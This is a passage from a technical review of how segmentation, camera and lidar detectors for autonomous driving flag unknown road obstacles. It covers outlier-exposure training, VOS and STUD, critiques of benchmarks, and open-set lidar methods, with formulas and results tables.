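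Resynthesis and DOoD both have lower AP on the obstacle track than on LostAndFound-NoKnown, but their FPR95 is also lower, which is an improvement. The rarity of unknown pixels may therefore account for part of the drop in AP. Galesso and colleagues attribute DOoD's drop to its coarse feature maps, which blur small obstacles. LostAndFound-NoKnown also has small obstacles, so coarse maps do not fully explain the drop. The two sets also differ in their objects and contain few distinct scenes, so small gaps between the columns mean little.

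Methods with high pixel scores again make many errors on whole obstacles. DaCUP's component F1 is 46.0% on the obstacle track and 51.1% on LostAndFound-NoKnown, while resynthesis reaches only 8.4% and 19.2%.

### Use in 2025 and 2026

Zhao and colleagues wrote in 2025 that interest in reconstruction methods had declined. DaCUP's AP on the obstacle track is well below that of the best mask-based detector, but DaCUP ranked third on LostAndFound-NoKnown in the comparison by Shoeb and colleagues.

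Some recent detectors reconstruct features instead of pixels. Dinomaly, first developed for industrial inspection, reconstructs the features of a pretrained vision network and flags the parts it reconstructs poorly. In *AD4AD* (2026), a comparison of such detectors on driving scenes, Dinomaly had the best pixel-level AP, at 66%. *AD4AD* also reports that tiny or distant objects tend to be missed and that curved roads can distort the score map.

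Other work still looks for obstacles on the road but doesn't reconstruct the image. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) fills in the outline of the predicted road and treats any gap in the road mask as a possible obstacle. It then uses CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to rule out ordinary cars and pedestrians. Lis and colleagues tested a similar first step on its own in 2020 with an older segmentation network and got an AP of 13.4% in daylight. A newer network may produce more accurate gaps, but if it labels a sofa as road, the mask has no gap there and CLIP never examines the sofa.

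## 2019–2024: training with pasted and generated outliers

SynBoost's largest gain in AP came from training its comparison network on real things that have no Cityscapes class. Outlier exposure applies this idea to the whole detector, training the network to give high OOD scores to objects that stand in for unknown ones. The aim is for the network to also give high scores to objects that were not in its training data, such as a sofa or a pallet.

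### A bet on stand-ins

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, added a second term to the usual loss of an image classifier:

L = E_in[−log p(y | x)] + λ · E_out[−(1/K) Σₖ log p(class k | x′)]

E_in is the average over training images x with correct class y, and E_out is the average over outlier images x′. The second term is smallest when all K classes have probability 1/K, so it trains the network not to favor any class when the input is an outlier. The OOD score is still the negative maximum softmax probability.

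Nobody can collect examples of everything a car might meet, so the method is useful only if networks also detect kinds of outliers they weren't trained on. To test this, Hendrycks and colleagues trained CIFAR classifiers with random web photographs as outliers and measured detection on other datasets, such as textures and house numbers. The average FPR95 fell from 34.9% to 9.5% for CIFAR-10 and from 62.7% to 38.5% for CIFAR-100. For a house-number classifier trained with only ordinary photographs as outliers, FPR95 on emojis fell from 11.4% to 0.3%.

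Outlier exposure partly corrected density models that assign too high a likelihood to unfamiliar images. For a PixelCNN++ trained on CIFAR-10, it raised the AUROC for detecting images of house numbers from 0.158 to 0.758, though FPR95 was still 86.9%.

Detection depended heavily on the choice of training outliers. When these were training images with added noise, the classifier quickly memorised the noise pattern and did not detect new kinds of outlier. The variety of outliers mattered more than their number. A CIFAR-10 classifier had an average AP of 78.5% with ten CIFAR-100 classes as outliers and 85.1% with 30, and further classes added almost nothing. Cutting the web photographs to 50,000 made hardly any difference.

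### Whole photographs in the training mix

*Entropy Maximization and Meta Classification for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Segmentation* (Chan, Rottmann and Gottschalk, 2020) applied the same loss to every pixel. The outliers came from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with outlined objects. The paper used 46,751 of these photographs, none of which contain a Cityscapes class such as a person or a car.

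They then retrained a finished Cityscapes network for four passes through its 2,975 training images, adding 297 random COCO photographs to each pass. Every pixel of a COCO photograph counted as an outlier. The loss was

L = (1 − λ) · E_in[−log p(y | x)] + λ · E_out[−(1/K) Σₖ log p(class k | x′)], with λ = 0.9

The outlier loss term is lowest exactly when softmax entropy is highest, so entropy serves as the OOD score. On the Lost and Found test images, AP rose from 46% to 76% and FPR95 fell from 35% to 9%.

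A network that assigns high entropy more readily also raises more false alarms, so Chan and colleagues added a filter called a meta classifier. For each connected region of high-entropy pixels, it computes 83 numbers from the softmax output, including the mean and variance of the entropy, the region's size and shape, and the predicted classes around it. A logistic regression then uses these numbers to classify the region as a real detection or a false alarm. Entropy is scaled from 0 to 1, and the table shows each version's errors on Lost and Found at the threshold of 0.3 or higher that gave the best F1.

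| Version | False alarms | Missed obstacles | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 158 | 1,084 | 1,242 |
| Outlier training only | 327 | 613 | 940 |
| Filter only | 412 | 302 | 714 |
| Outlier training and filter | 290 | 308 | 598 |

The filter alone removes more errors than the training alone. However, it had the advantage of being trained on labelled regions of the Lost and Found test set, with only the region under evaluation left out. Because the dataset consists of video sequences, the filter's training data probably included the same obstacle in a neighbouring frame. The counting is also lenient, since an obstacle counts as found if a single pixel of it lies in a flagged region.

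### One pasted image

*Pixel-wise Energy-biased Abstention Learning for Anomaly Segmentation on Complex Urban Driving Scenes*, the paper behind the PEBAL method, argues that training on whole COCO photographs as outliers is unstable, because they contain only outlier pixels, and that it doesn't show the network unknown objects within a street scene. PEBAL instead cuts objects out of COCO along their labelled outlines and pastes them into Cityscapes images. It labels the pasted pixels "unknown" and keeps the usual labels for the rest of the street. Zhao and colleagues describe an earlier detector, from 2018, that learned from ImageNet objects pasted onto street scenes in much the same way.

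Suppose the pasted object is a sofa on the road, and the network has only the classes road, car and building. A pixel on the sofa has the logits (6, 3, 1), and a pixel on the asphalt beside it has (9, 2, 1). The network classifies both as road, with probabilities of 0.947 and 0.999. Their energies are −6.06 and −9.00.

The table shows two ways to correct the sofa pixel. A slope is the rate at which a loss changes as a logit increases, so training lowers logits with a positive slope and raises those with a negative one.

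| Sofa pixel | Road | Car | Building |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Probability p | 0.947 | 0.047 | 0.006 |
| Slope of the entropy-maximization loss, p − 1/3 | +0.61 | −0.29 | −0.33 |
| Slope of log Σ exp(zₖ), p | +0.95 | +0.05 | +0.01 |

Entropy maximization lowers the road logit and raises the other two until all three are equal. Its gradients with respect to the logits sum to zero, so the average logit doesn't change. PEBAL and the 2022 method DenseHybrid lower log Σ exp(zₖ), the negative of the energy, which lowers every logit. This is a natural choice if energy is the OOD score.

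PEBAL sets two margins on a pixel's energy E. The loss is max(0, E − m_in)² for an ordinary pixel and max(0, m_out − E)² for an outlier pixel. With invented margins of m_in = −8 and m_out = −3, the asphalt has no loss because its energy is already below −8. The sofa has a loss of about 9.3, and training pushes its logits down until its energy rises to −3.

PEBAL also gives the network an extra "unknown" class. If p_u is the probability of that class, the abstention loss for a pixel with the known label y is

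−log( p(y | x) + p_u / a ), with a = E²

(The printed formula has logits in place of the probabilities, but a logit can be negative, which may leave the logarithm undefined.) The number a sets the penalty for abstaining. On the asphalt, a is 81, so a network that moved all its probability from "road" to "unknown" would incur a loss of log 81, or about 4.4. On the sofa, a starts at about 37 and falls to 9 as the energy rises to −3, so the penalty falls too, whereas a fixed penalty would be the same for both pixels.

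Two further terms discourage large differences in energy between neighbouring pixels and large energies overall. After training, the OOD score is the smoothed energy over the known classes and does not use the "unknown" class.

Grcić, Bevandić and Šegvić (2022), in *DenseHybrid*, also train on pasted images, but they combine the energy with a discriminator, a small extra output that estimates the probability that a pixel belongs to an outlier. The score is

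s(x) = log P(out | x) − log Σₖ exp(zₖ) = log P(out | x) + E(x)

If the discriminator gives the sofa 0.8 and the asphalt 0.01, their scores are −6.3 and −13.6. The energy accounts for about 2.9 of the difference and the discriminator for about 4.4.

Grcić and colleagues use a two-dimensional toy dataset to explain why they combine a discriminator with a density model. A discriminator alone accepts unknown points in areas the training outliers did not cover, and a density model alone assigns too much probability to areas without training data. Because the two make different mistakes, each can detect some outliers that the other misses.

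Their loss trains all the outputs together:

L = −E_in[log p(y | x) + log P(in | x)] − β · E_out[log P(out | x) − log Σₖ exp(zₖ)]

Treating Σ exp(zₖ) as a density normally requires dividing it by a constant that is infeasible to compute for large images. Grcić and colleagues start from the difference in log-density between outliers and ordinary pixels, where the constant cancels. They then drop the density term for ordinary pixels, on the grounds that the classification loss already raises the correct logit.

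Liu and colleagues made the same argument for energy, and it has the same gap, because lowering all logits equally reduces this loss without separating the sofa from the asphalt. PEBAL's margins limit the reward for such a shift.

### Gains on real obstacles

Shoeb and colleagues provide the cleanest measurement of what outliers contribute. They computed softmax entropy on their DINOv2 network, without a filter, before and after training it to maximize entropy on COCO outliers.

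| Test set and training | AP | FPR95 | Component F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle track, no outliers | 42.73% | 4.27% | 15.04% |
| Obstacle track, with outliers | 81.51% | 0.99% | 38.92% |
| LostAndFound-NoKnown, no outliers | 36.87% | 14.86% | 30.37% |
| LostAndFound-NoKnown, with outliers | 85.42% | 1.15% | 58.80% |

Even if the 42.73% is a misprint, the conclusion holds, since the gain on LostAndFound-NoKnown is even larger.

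The gain is smaller for detectors that are already good. The mask-based method RbA had an AP of 87.85% on the obstacle track without outliers and 95.12% with them, although its FPR95 fell from 3.33% to 0.08%. Detectors can also do well without outliers. PixOOD, which uses pretrained features and no outliers, had an AP of 88.90% on the same track, slightly above DenseHybrid (87.08%) and entropy maximization with the filter (85.07%).

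The PEBAL paper reports the best results on four benchmarks, but in the comparison by Shoeb and colleagues, PEBAL had an AP of 4.98% on the obstacle track, compared with 15.72% for plain maximum softmax. Its FPR95 was 12.68%, and on average only 7.55% of a flagged region lay on an obstacle, so most of what it flagged was ordinary road. Shoeb and colleagues do not explain this result. Pasted objects and the energy score are not enough to cause the failure, because DenseHybrid uses both and did not fail in this way.

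### The cost in known-class accuracy

Retraining a network to assign low confidence to outlier pixels can make it less accurate on the known classes. In their own runs, Shoeb and colleagues found that entropy maximization lowered mIoU on those classes by 1.6 points and RbA's outlier training lowered it by 2.5. They consider this highly undesirable because a car has to recognize the known classes all the time and meets unknown objects far less often.

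The drop in mIoU may depend on the network. Chan and colleagues saw it fall from 90% to 89% with a strong segmentation network, but from 80% to 76% with a lighter one, which is closer to what a car could run in real time.

PEBAL retrains only the last block of the network, and its paper says that this preserves accuracy on the original data. Zhao and colleagues nevertheless list it, along with DenseHybrid and entropy maximization, among the methods that affect the known classes. The one outlier-trained method they list as having no effect is residual pattern learning (RPL), which freezes the segmentation network and trains a separate module beside it. If h(x) stands for the network's early features, A for its middle layers and S for its final ones, the two outputs are

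known classes: S(A(h(x)))
OOD detection: S(A(h(x)) + R(h(x)))

Only the module R learns from outliers, so the known-class map is the same as before. R adds a correction to the features that makes the final layers uncertain about unknown objects. A further loss pulls the features of ordinary pixels together and pushes those of outliers away, across different kinds of scene. Zhao and colleagues point out that the known-class map and the OOD map can disagree. The OOD map might flag a region that the known-class map labels entirely as road, and the planner would have to decide which one to use.

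The usual mIoU also misses part of the loss in accuracy, because it ignores the errors made when the detector's alarms replace class labels. Grcić and colleagues propose an "open" mIoU that sets the threshold to catch 95% of unknown pixels, relabels every flagged pixel as unknown, and counts the resulting errors against the known classes. With a perfect detector, it would equal the ordinary mIoU. If a network segmented the road perfectly but the detector wrongly flagged 10% of it, the road's overlap would drop from 100% to 90%. False alarms could thus lower the score by far more than the one or two points lost in retraining.

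Raising the entropy threshold reduces the loss of segmentation accuracy but causes the detector to miss more objects. In tests by Chan and colleagues, relabelling high-entropy pixels as unknown changed the Cityscapes mIoU by less than a point at thresholds of 0.3 or more. At 0.2, it lowered the mIoU by 3 points for the retrained network and 5 points for the original network.

### Unknown objects or traces of pasting

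A network trained on pasted objects may learn to recognise sharp edges and other traces of pasting instead of unknown objects. Hendrycks and colleagues suspected a similar shortcut in their text experiments, where detection improved significantly after they made the outlier texts more like the training texts. Whole COCO photographs have no pasted edges, but a network trained with them as outliers might learn only that they are not Cityscapes images.

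Results on real obstacles rule out the extreme version of this objection. Lost and Found contains real objects photographed in surroundings that look like Cityscapes, and outlier training greatly improved detection there. Chan and colleagues reported that AP rose by 30 points on Lost and Found and by 53 points, from 28% to 81%, on the public images of Fishyscapes Static, where the objects are pasted. Pasted edges cannot explain the larger gain, because they trained on whole photographs. The pasted objects may have looked more like those in COCO.

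Overfitting to the kinds of object in COCO is harder to rule out. Chan and colleagues note that some test objects, such as styrofoam and a bloated plastic bag, were new to the network, while others, such as dogs, resembled animals in the outlier set. Outlier training reduced misses in all four of the dataset's hazard groups, including crates and the group with pallets and tyres. But another group is children, who belong to the known class "person". Flagging a child on the road may be useful, but it is not a correct detection of a new class, so part of the improvement may come from higher uncertainty about familiar classes in unusual places.

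Poorly chosen outliers can make detection worse. Before turning to COCO, Chan and colleagues tried the void class of Cityscapes as outliers. The network got better at finding void objects in other Cityscapes images, but its AP on Lost and Found fell from 46% to 17% because entropy also rose on many ordinary pixels. They attribute this to the void class's lack of variety. The same class had helped SynBoost, perhaps because its comparison network also used a reconstructed image.

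Researchers have tried to make the stand-ins more convincing. Gao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Generalize or Detect?*, mention earlier work that uses style transfer to match a pasted object to its background. Another option is to generate the outliers with a network that learns alongside the classifier. Hendrycks and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with a generative adversarial network, which produced images close to the border between known classes. The classifier's FPR95 was 37.3%, compared with 32.3% for an ordinary one, and it fell to 11.8% after further training with real photographs. (Some object detectors generate outliers as feature vectors instead of images.)

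Gao and colleagues use a diffusion model to generate the entire street, so that the unknown object and its surroundings come from the same process:

1. They cut the outline of an unknown object from another dataset and paste it into a street's label map, not into the photograph.
2. ControlNet, an add-on that lets a diffusion model follow a given layout, turns the label map into an image. A text prompt names the object and specifies the place, time of day and weather.
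3. Pretrained segmentation models check the object's region and discard images where the object is missing or has come out as a known class.

The third step, the check, is necessary because the generative model often fails to draw the requested object, especially in places where that object rarely occurs. Some errors remain, so training also ignores the pixels in the generated images that have the largest segmentation loss. The check might also remove some useful examples, because it would treat a well-drawn sofa as a failure if a segmentation model mistook it for a car.

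Other methods use a diffusion model to repaint only part of a real photograph, but Gao and colleagues argue that the new patch may not match the rest of the scene. They instead generate the whole image, which avoids this mismatch and also varies the weather and the look of known objects. They use this variation to train the network to tell new objects from new conditions. Their training still includes pasted COCO objects. In 2025, Shoeb and colleagues wrote that little research had examined how much the choice of outliers matters, and that different methods use different outlier datasets, which makes their published scores hard to compare.

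## 2018–2026: unknown objects in camera object detectors

In segmentation, each pixel of a sofa in the lane gets an OOD score, but an object detector produces a score for the sofa only if it draws a box around it. Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector, first marks regions that may contain an object and then assigns each region to a known class or to the background. Detectors usually produce about a thousand candidate boxes per image, then drop those below a confidence threshold. A sofa can go wrong at several points:

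- The detector draws a box around it and confidently labels it "car".
- The classifier treats the region as background, or gives every known class too little confidence, and the box disappears.
- The proposal stage never marks the region at all.

An OOD score computed on the final boxes can correct only the false "car" label. The other failures result partly from normal training, which teaches detectors to find the known classes and ignore everything else (Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues, 2025, *FindMeIfYouCan*).

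### Repeated passes with dropout

Miller, Nicholson and colleagues were the first to apply Monte Carlo dropout to object detection, in *Dropout Sampling for Robust Object Detection in Open-Set Conditions* (2017). They used SSD, a detector that proposes and classifies boxes in a single stage. Each pass produces slightly different boxes, so boxes for the same object must be grouped before their class probabilities can be averaged. In one example image, a single pass produced 9 boxes and 42 passes produced 393. Miller and colleagues grouped boxes that overlapped by at least 95%, which left 29 groups. They then rejected any group whose averaged probabilities had an entropy above a threshold.

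The method was tested on 30,000 rendered images of indoor scenes. The images contain 182 kinds of object, 100 of which are not among the COCO classes the detector was trained on. The table shows each version's results at the threshold that gave it the highest F1 score.

| Version | Precision | Recall of known objects | Unknowns accepted as known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard SSD | 32.8% | 16.5% | 18,331 |
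| Standard SSD, entropy threshold | 39.2% | 16.0% | 12,638 |
| Dropout, 42 passes, entropy threshold | 34.7% | 27.8% | 32,034 |

Miller and colleagues emphasise that dropout raised recall by 12.3% at equal precision, and precision by 15.1% at equal recall. But at its best F1, it accepted 75% more unknowns than the standard detector. Some of these are the same object counted more than once, because the strict grouping leaves several groups per object. Using the entropy of a single pass reduced accepted unknowns by 31% and lowered recall by only half a point, which looks like a better trade-off for a car that has to process every frame quickly.

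*Evaluating Merging Strategies for Sampling-based Uncertainty Techniques in Object Detection* (2018) noted that nobody had analysed how the choice of grouping method affects the results of these techniques. Montoya and colleagues credit *The Overlooked Elephant of Object Detection* (Dhamija, Günther and colleagues, 2020) with formalising open-set object detection, in which a detector has to find known and unknown objects at the same time. Dhamija and colleagues were concerned that detectors often label unknown objects as known ones with very high confidence.

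### VOS: outliers sampled from the features

Outlier exposure needs images of stand-in unknowns. Du, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *VOS*, generated the stand-ins as feature vectors instead, so their method (Virtual Outlier Synthesis) needs no outlier images. It works on Faster R-CNN as follows:

1. For each labelled object, take the features just before the logits. Fit a Gaussian to each known class, with one covariance matrix for all classes, as in the Mahalanobis detector. For BDD100K, the fit uses the 300 most recent objects of each class and changes as training proceeds.
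2. Draw 10,000 samples from each Gaussian and keep the least likely one as a virtual outlier.
3. Pass the outlier through the last layer to get its logits, and compute an energy E in which each class has a learned weight.
4. Train a small network φ to separate the energies of known objects from those of virtual outliers.

The additional loss is

L_unc = E_out[log(1 + exp(−φ(E(v))))] + E_in[log(1 + exp(φ(E(x))))]

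where v is a virtual outlier and x a known object. The loss is small when φ is strongly positive for outliers and strongly negative for known objects, so φ(E) can serve as the OOD score. Du and colleagues add 0.1 times this loss to the usual detection loss, but only for the last third of training. Earlier on, the features do not separate the classes well enough for the Gaussians to mean much.

In the Mahalanobis example with invented cars and trucks, which has two features, the least likely of 10,000 car samples would typically have a squared Mahalanobis distance of about 19 from the car average, close to the 18.25 of the point (−3, 2). Because the sampling rule uses only the car distribution, that sample could also land near (8.7, 0), which is far from the car average but typical of a truck. Real features have many more dimensions, so a random sample is less likely to land in another class.

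The exact placement of the outliers in VOS may matter less than expected from its design. With Pascal VOC as the training data and COCO photographs as the unknowns, VOS had an AUROC of 88.7%. Replacing its outliers with plain Gaussian noise still gave 86.0%, and the energy score without outlier training gave 83.7%. Training on real outlier photographs gave 90.2%. Regions that the detector had classed as background worked badly as outliers, with AUROCs of 63% to 77%.

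### STUD: unknowns from video

Driving videos contain many unlabelled objects, such as billboards, traffic cones and street lights. *Unknown-Aware Object Detection* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2022) introduced STUD, a successor to VOS that trains on them. For each frame, STUD randomly picks three others from within nine frames on either side and collects their candidate objects. It ranks the candidates by energy and keeps the middle fifth, because those with very low energy may be known objects and those with very high energy may be plain background.

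STUD then builds one artificial unknown for every known object i in the original frame. If sᵢⱼ is the squared distance between the encoded features of object i and candidate j, the unknown is a weighted average of the candidates' features hⱼ:

oᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼhⱼ, with αᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sᵢₖ)

If the known object is a car and the candidates are a van, a tree and a billboard at squared distances of 1, 2 and 4, their weights are 0.04, 0.11 and 0.84, so the blend is mostly billboard with a little tree. Training then uses nearly the same energy loss as VOS to separate these blends from the known objects.

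Both methods count known objects as the positives, so their FPR95 is again a miss rate. Here it is the share of boxes on the unknown images that the detector accepts as known. The table gives miss rates for Faster R-CNN trained on BDD100K. Open Images is another general photo collection, and nuImages consists of driving scenes. CSI is an earlier method that adds training tasks with rotated images.

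| Method | COCO (VOS test) | Open Images (VOS test) | COCO (STUD test) | nuImages (STUD test) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 80.9% | 79.0% | 90.1% | 94.0% |
| Energy | 60.1% | 55.0% | 78.4% | 86.0% |
| Mahalanobis | 57.7% | 60.2% | 63.1% | 79.0% |
| CSI | 47.1% | 37.1% | 69.4% | 80.1% |
| VOS | 44.3% | 35.5% | – | – |
| STUD | – | – | 52.2% | 77.6% |

The two COCO columns are not comparable. The VOS test has ten known classes, while the STUD test omits traffic lights and signs, leaving eight, and uses video frames for training. The STUD paper does not report a result for VOS, so the table cannot show whether STUD is an improvement.

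On driving data, VOS leads CSI by only 2.8 and 1.5 points, while its own results vary between training runs with standard deviations of 2.0 and 1.7 points. VOS preserves detection quality better than CSI, with a mean average precision (mAP) on the known classes of 31.3%, against 30.6% for CSI and 31.2% for the ordinary detector.

STUD beats the next-best method on COCO by 10.9 points with the ResNet-50 used in the table, but by only half a point with RegNet. Changing the weight of its extra loss from 0.05 to 0.04 raises the miss rate on COCO from 52.2% to 59.5%, and changing it to 0.06 raises the rate to 57.4%. Du and colleagues tested these weights on the same unknown datasets as their main results, so the choice of 0.05 may have benefited from the test data. For VOS, they used noisy versions of known images instead.

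The nuImages column is probably the most relevant to driving, and it has the worst results. Even STUD accepts more than three quarters of the boxes there, and its AUROC falls from 85.7% on COCO to 75.7%. COCO photographs look quite different from car camera images, so a score can do well on COCO by responding to the type of photograph rather than to the object.

### Missing boxes and the corrected test

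The test introduced with VOS became the standard. It counts every box on an ordinary driving image as correct and every box on an image with unknown objects as wrong, without checking what the box contains. Montoya and colleagues give the example of a photograph of camels in which the detector finds no camel but draws a false "car" box elsewhere. A method that flags the false car gets full credit, even though the camels were never detected.

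The count is valid only if the unknown images contain no known classes. Montoya and colleagues found people or parts of people in 106 of them and dining tables, which are a Pascal VOC class, in 142. The overlap was much smaller for BDD100K. Comparing their counts with those in the VOS paper suggests that they removed 7 of 1,880 COCO images and 66 of 1,761 Open Images photographs, all because they contained people.

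The larger problem for driving was images in which the detector predicted no boxes. Faster R-CNN trained on BDD100K predicted none in 45% of the images from COCO and 59% of those from Open Images. With VOS training, the shares were 40% and 54%. Images without predicted boxes do not affect AUROC or FPR95, however many unknown objects they contain. VOS is meant to ensure that any box the detector accepts contains a known object. Du and colleagues acknowledge that drawing boxes around unknown objects was not its aim.

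The corrected benchmark has 7,767 images, split by how closely the unknown objects resemble the known ones. For Pascal VOC, zebras and laptops are "near" because they resemble horses and televisions, and less similar objects are "far". The "farther" split contains the remaining COCO and Open Images photographs for BDD100K, which are even less like its driving scenes. BDD100K has no near split, so the benchmark does not test detectors on the unfamiliar vehicles that make near-distribution shifts difficult on roads.

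Montoya and colleagues also check predicted boxes against the labelled unknown objects, requiring an overlap of at least 50%. If N is the number of labelled unknowns, they report

share found = (unknowns boxed and flagged) / N
share mislabelled = (unknowns boxed and accepted as a known class) / N

The last column of the table gives the remainder, which is approximately the share of unknown objects that the detector ignored. All the unknown objects in the table come from COCO. RT-DETR is a newer, transformer-based detector.

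| Detector and split | OOD score | AUROC | Found | Mislabelled | Ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, VOC, near | Energy | 86.5% | 24.8% | 16.0% | 59% |
| Faster R-CNN, VOC, near | Mahalanobis | 59.8% | 0.2% | 44.6% | 55% |
| Faster R-CNN, VOC, far | Energy | 82.3% | 9.9% | 9.8% | 80% |
| Faster R-CNN, VOC, far | Mahalanobis | 64.9% | 0.1% | 20.6% | 79% |
| Faster R-CNN, BDD100K, farther | Energy | 72.4% | 3.0% | 2.0% | 95% |
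| Faster R-CNN, BDD100K, farther | Mahalanobis | 89.5% | 3.1% | 2.0% | 95% |
| RT-DETR, BDD100K, farther | Energy | 57.9% | 0.0% | 28.6% | 71% |
| RT-DETR, BDD100K, farther | Mahalanobis | 99.1% | 25.0% | 0.2% | 75% |

AUROC can be misleading. In the last row, the Mahalanobis distance separates the boxes almost perfectly, yet the detector never boxes three quarters of the unknown objects. Replacing Faster R-CNN with RT-DETR increases the share found from 3% to 25%, far more than switching between the two scores does on Faster R-CNN. Lowering the confidence threshold would also let more boxes through, though presumably more false ones too.

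Object detectors locate near unknowns more easily than far ones, whereas image classifiers usually have more trouble with near unknowns. Near unknowns are easier to locate because a detector trained on horses will at least draw a box around a zebra, but it is also more likely to accept the zebra as a horse. Similarly, an unfamiliar delivery vehicle would probably get a box with the wrong label, while a sofa would be more likely to get no box.

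No score is best for every detector and dataset. Energy works well and Mahalanobis badly on Faster R-CNN trained on Pascal VOC, but the order is reversed on RT-DETR trained on BDD100K. VOS also loses its lead on driving data. It has an AUROC of 86.9% against COCO in its own paper, ahead of 84.9% for Mahalanobis, but Montoya and colleagues measured 84.8% for VOS and 89.5% for Mahalanobis. Removing seven images can hardly explain the discrepancy, so differences in implementation are the more likely cause.

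The order changes again when the scores are ranked by the share of unknown objects they find. Montoya and colleagues tested eleven scores on the VOS-trained detector with BDD100K and COCO. DDU, which measures density in feature space, had the third-highest AUROC at 92.2%, but it found only 2.9% of the unknown objects, compared with 4.7% for VOS's own energy score.

These shares are accurate only if every unknown object is labeled, and Montoya and colleagues note that some are not. The labeled objects also include carrots and spoons, which a car could safely ignore. The 95% in the table is therefore not an estimate of the share of hazards a driving detector would miss.

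### Real corner cases from driving data

CODA and OpenAD collect unusual objects from real driving recordings. According to *OpenAD* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2024), CODA has 1,500 scenes with about 5,900 boxed objects in 34 classes. Its creators found candidate objects with lidar, which can miss nails and cables lying on the road, or a sign on a wall.

To build OpenAD, Xia and colleagues started with camera images from five driving datasets. They used a multimodal language model, which accepts images as well as text, to pick out scenes containing something unusual. People then checked the selection and drew or corrected the bounding boxes. OpenAD contains 2,000 scenes, with 6,597 newly labelled objects and 13,164 common ones, in 206 classes altogether. The newly labelled objects include open manholes, cement blocks and tangled wires, as well as familiar things in unusual states, such as a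 car with its doors open or a bicycle hanging from the back of a car.

A language model also named the objects, with about 90% accuracy overall but only about 65% on 30 difficult examples. Open manholes and fallen wires were among the objects that were hard for such models to identify. People also checked the names, but the selection may still favour objects that language models can detect, because people saw only the scenes that had passed the model's filter.

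The annotations show whether each object's class appears in the training data of each source dataset, so researchers can measure recall separately for familiar and unfamiliar classes, and for scenes from inside and outside the training datasets. A prediction counts as correct only if both its position and its name are close enough to the label. In 2D, the box overlap must reach a limit between 50% and 95%. In 3D, the distance between the predicted and true centres must not exceed a limit between 0.5 and 4 metres. For names, the similarity of their CLIP features must reach a limit of 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9.

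This makes OpenAD a test of recognition more than of OOD detection. A detector that boxed an open manhole and labelled it "unknown object" would probably get little credit, though that warning might be enough for the car. The benchmark mainly suits open-vocabulary detectors, which match image regions with text and can name classes outside a fixed list. Xia and colleagues found that these general models perform worse than specialised driving detectors on common objects but better on scenes from unfamiliar datasets. They propose combining the two because the general models' precision is still too low for them to replace the specialised ones.

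## 2019–2026: unknown objects in lidar object detectors

A lidar object detector, like a camera detector, can give an unknown object the wrong label or no box, but it uses different information. *3DOS* (2022), a benchmark for recognising new kinds of object in point clouds, attributes much of the difficulty to the lack of colour, texture and surroundings. Each of its point clouds shows a single object without its original scale. A scan from a car, by contrast, keeps the object's real dimensions and the street around it, and usually records how strongly each point reflects the laser (its intensity). Shape and size are still the main cues, so a police car may look much like any other car.

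Distant objects also return very few points. The 32-beam sensor used for the nuScenes driving dataset has about 1.3 degrees between neighbouring beams. At 10 metres, the beams are 23 cm apart vertically, so three or four of them hit a sofa 80 cm high. At 50 metres, they are about 1.2 metres apart, and at most one hits the sofa.

### From points to boxes

PointPillars, a fast and widely used lidar detector, works in four steps:

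1. It divides the ground into small squares and groups the points above each square into a vertical pillar.
2. A small network turns the points in each pillar into a feature vector. Together, the vectors form an image of the scene from above.
3. An ordinary two-dimensional convolutional network processes this image into a feature map.
4. Each pixel of the map has several predefined boxes, called anchors. The last layers give each anchor a class and a confidence, and adjust its position, size and direction.

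Every predicted box therefore corresponds to a pixel of the feature map, and an OOD detector can use the feature vector at that pixel. CenterPoint, which most of the later studies use, predicts maps of object centres instead of using anchors. An OOD detector can read its features at the centre of each box.

### Early open-set detectors

Wong, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Identifying Unknown Instances for Autonomous Driving*, grouped the points of unknown objects without first drawing boxes around them. Their network, OSIS, gives each point i an embedding φᵢ, a vector of F numbers that should be similar for points on the same object. It also predicts a prototype for each known object and for the road, with a mean μₖ and a variance σₖ². The match between a point and a prototype is

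−‖φᵢ − μₖ‖² / (2σₖ²) − (F/2) · log σₖ²

OSIS treats a point as unknown if all of its match scores fall below a learned constant. It then clusters the unknown points by their distance in both physical space and embedding space.

Wong and colleagues trained OSIS on drives in North American cities, with vehicles, pedestrians, motorbikes and road as the known classes. OSIS found 71.3% of the labelled unknown objects in the test drives and 66.5% in a separate collection of rare objects, such as forklifts, tractors and horses. An object counted as found if the overlap between the prediction and the label exceeded 50%.

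These figures measure only recall. Wong and colleagues did not count false alarms because their labels leave out fixed objects, such as flags attached to buildings. The training loss also used points outside the known classes as examples of "unknown", so OSIS probably learned to treat trees and walls as unknown along with horses. *Open-Set LiDAR Panoptic Segmentation Guided by Uncertainty-Aware Learning* (2025) continues this line of work with a network that estimates its own uncertainty.

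*Open-set 3D Object Detection* (Cen, Yun and colleagues, 2021) began with the simplest approach, relabelling every low-confidence box as "unknown". In one scene, the detector had split a golf cart into two pedestrians and a cyclist. Relabelling those boxes would produce three unknown objects instead of one, with boxes the size of people and bicycles.

Their method, MLUC, gives each of the C known classes a fixed prototype m_t, a vector with C in position t and zeros elsewhere. Training pulls the embedding f(x) of a known object towards its own prototype and pushes it away from the others. Cen and colleagues expect unknown objects to end up in the middle, so the OOD score is

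s(x) = −Σ_t ‖f(x) − m_t‖²

With four classes, the score is −96 at any prototype and −48 at the centre, (1, 1, 1, 1). But an embedding far outside all the clusters scores even lower than a prototype, so MLUC would accept that object as known, while the Mahalanobis distance would flag it as unknown.

MLUC then picks a random point in each suspicious box, collects neighbouring points that seem to belong to the same object, and draws a new box around them. Cen and colleagues tested it on UDI, their recordings from an industrial park, and on KITTI, an older public driving dataset. The table gives the AP for boxes around unknown objects.

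| Method | Golf carts and forklifts (UDI) | Vans and trucks (KITTI) |
|---|---|---|
| Low softmax confidence | 3.0% | 3.9% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.1% | 2.6% |
| OSIS, with boxes added | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| MLUC | 13.2% | 9.7% |
| Detector trained on these classes | 61.7% | 80.6% |

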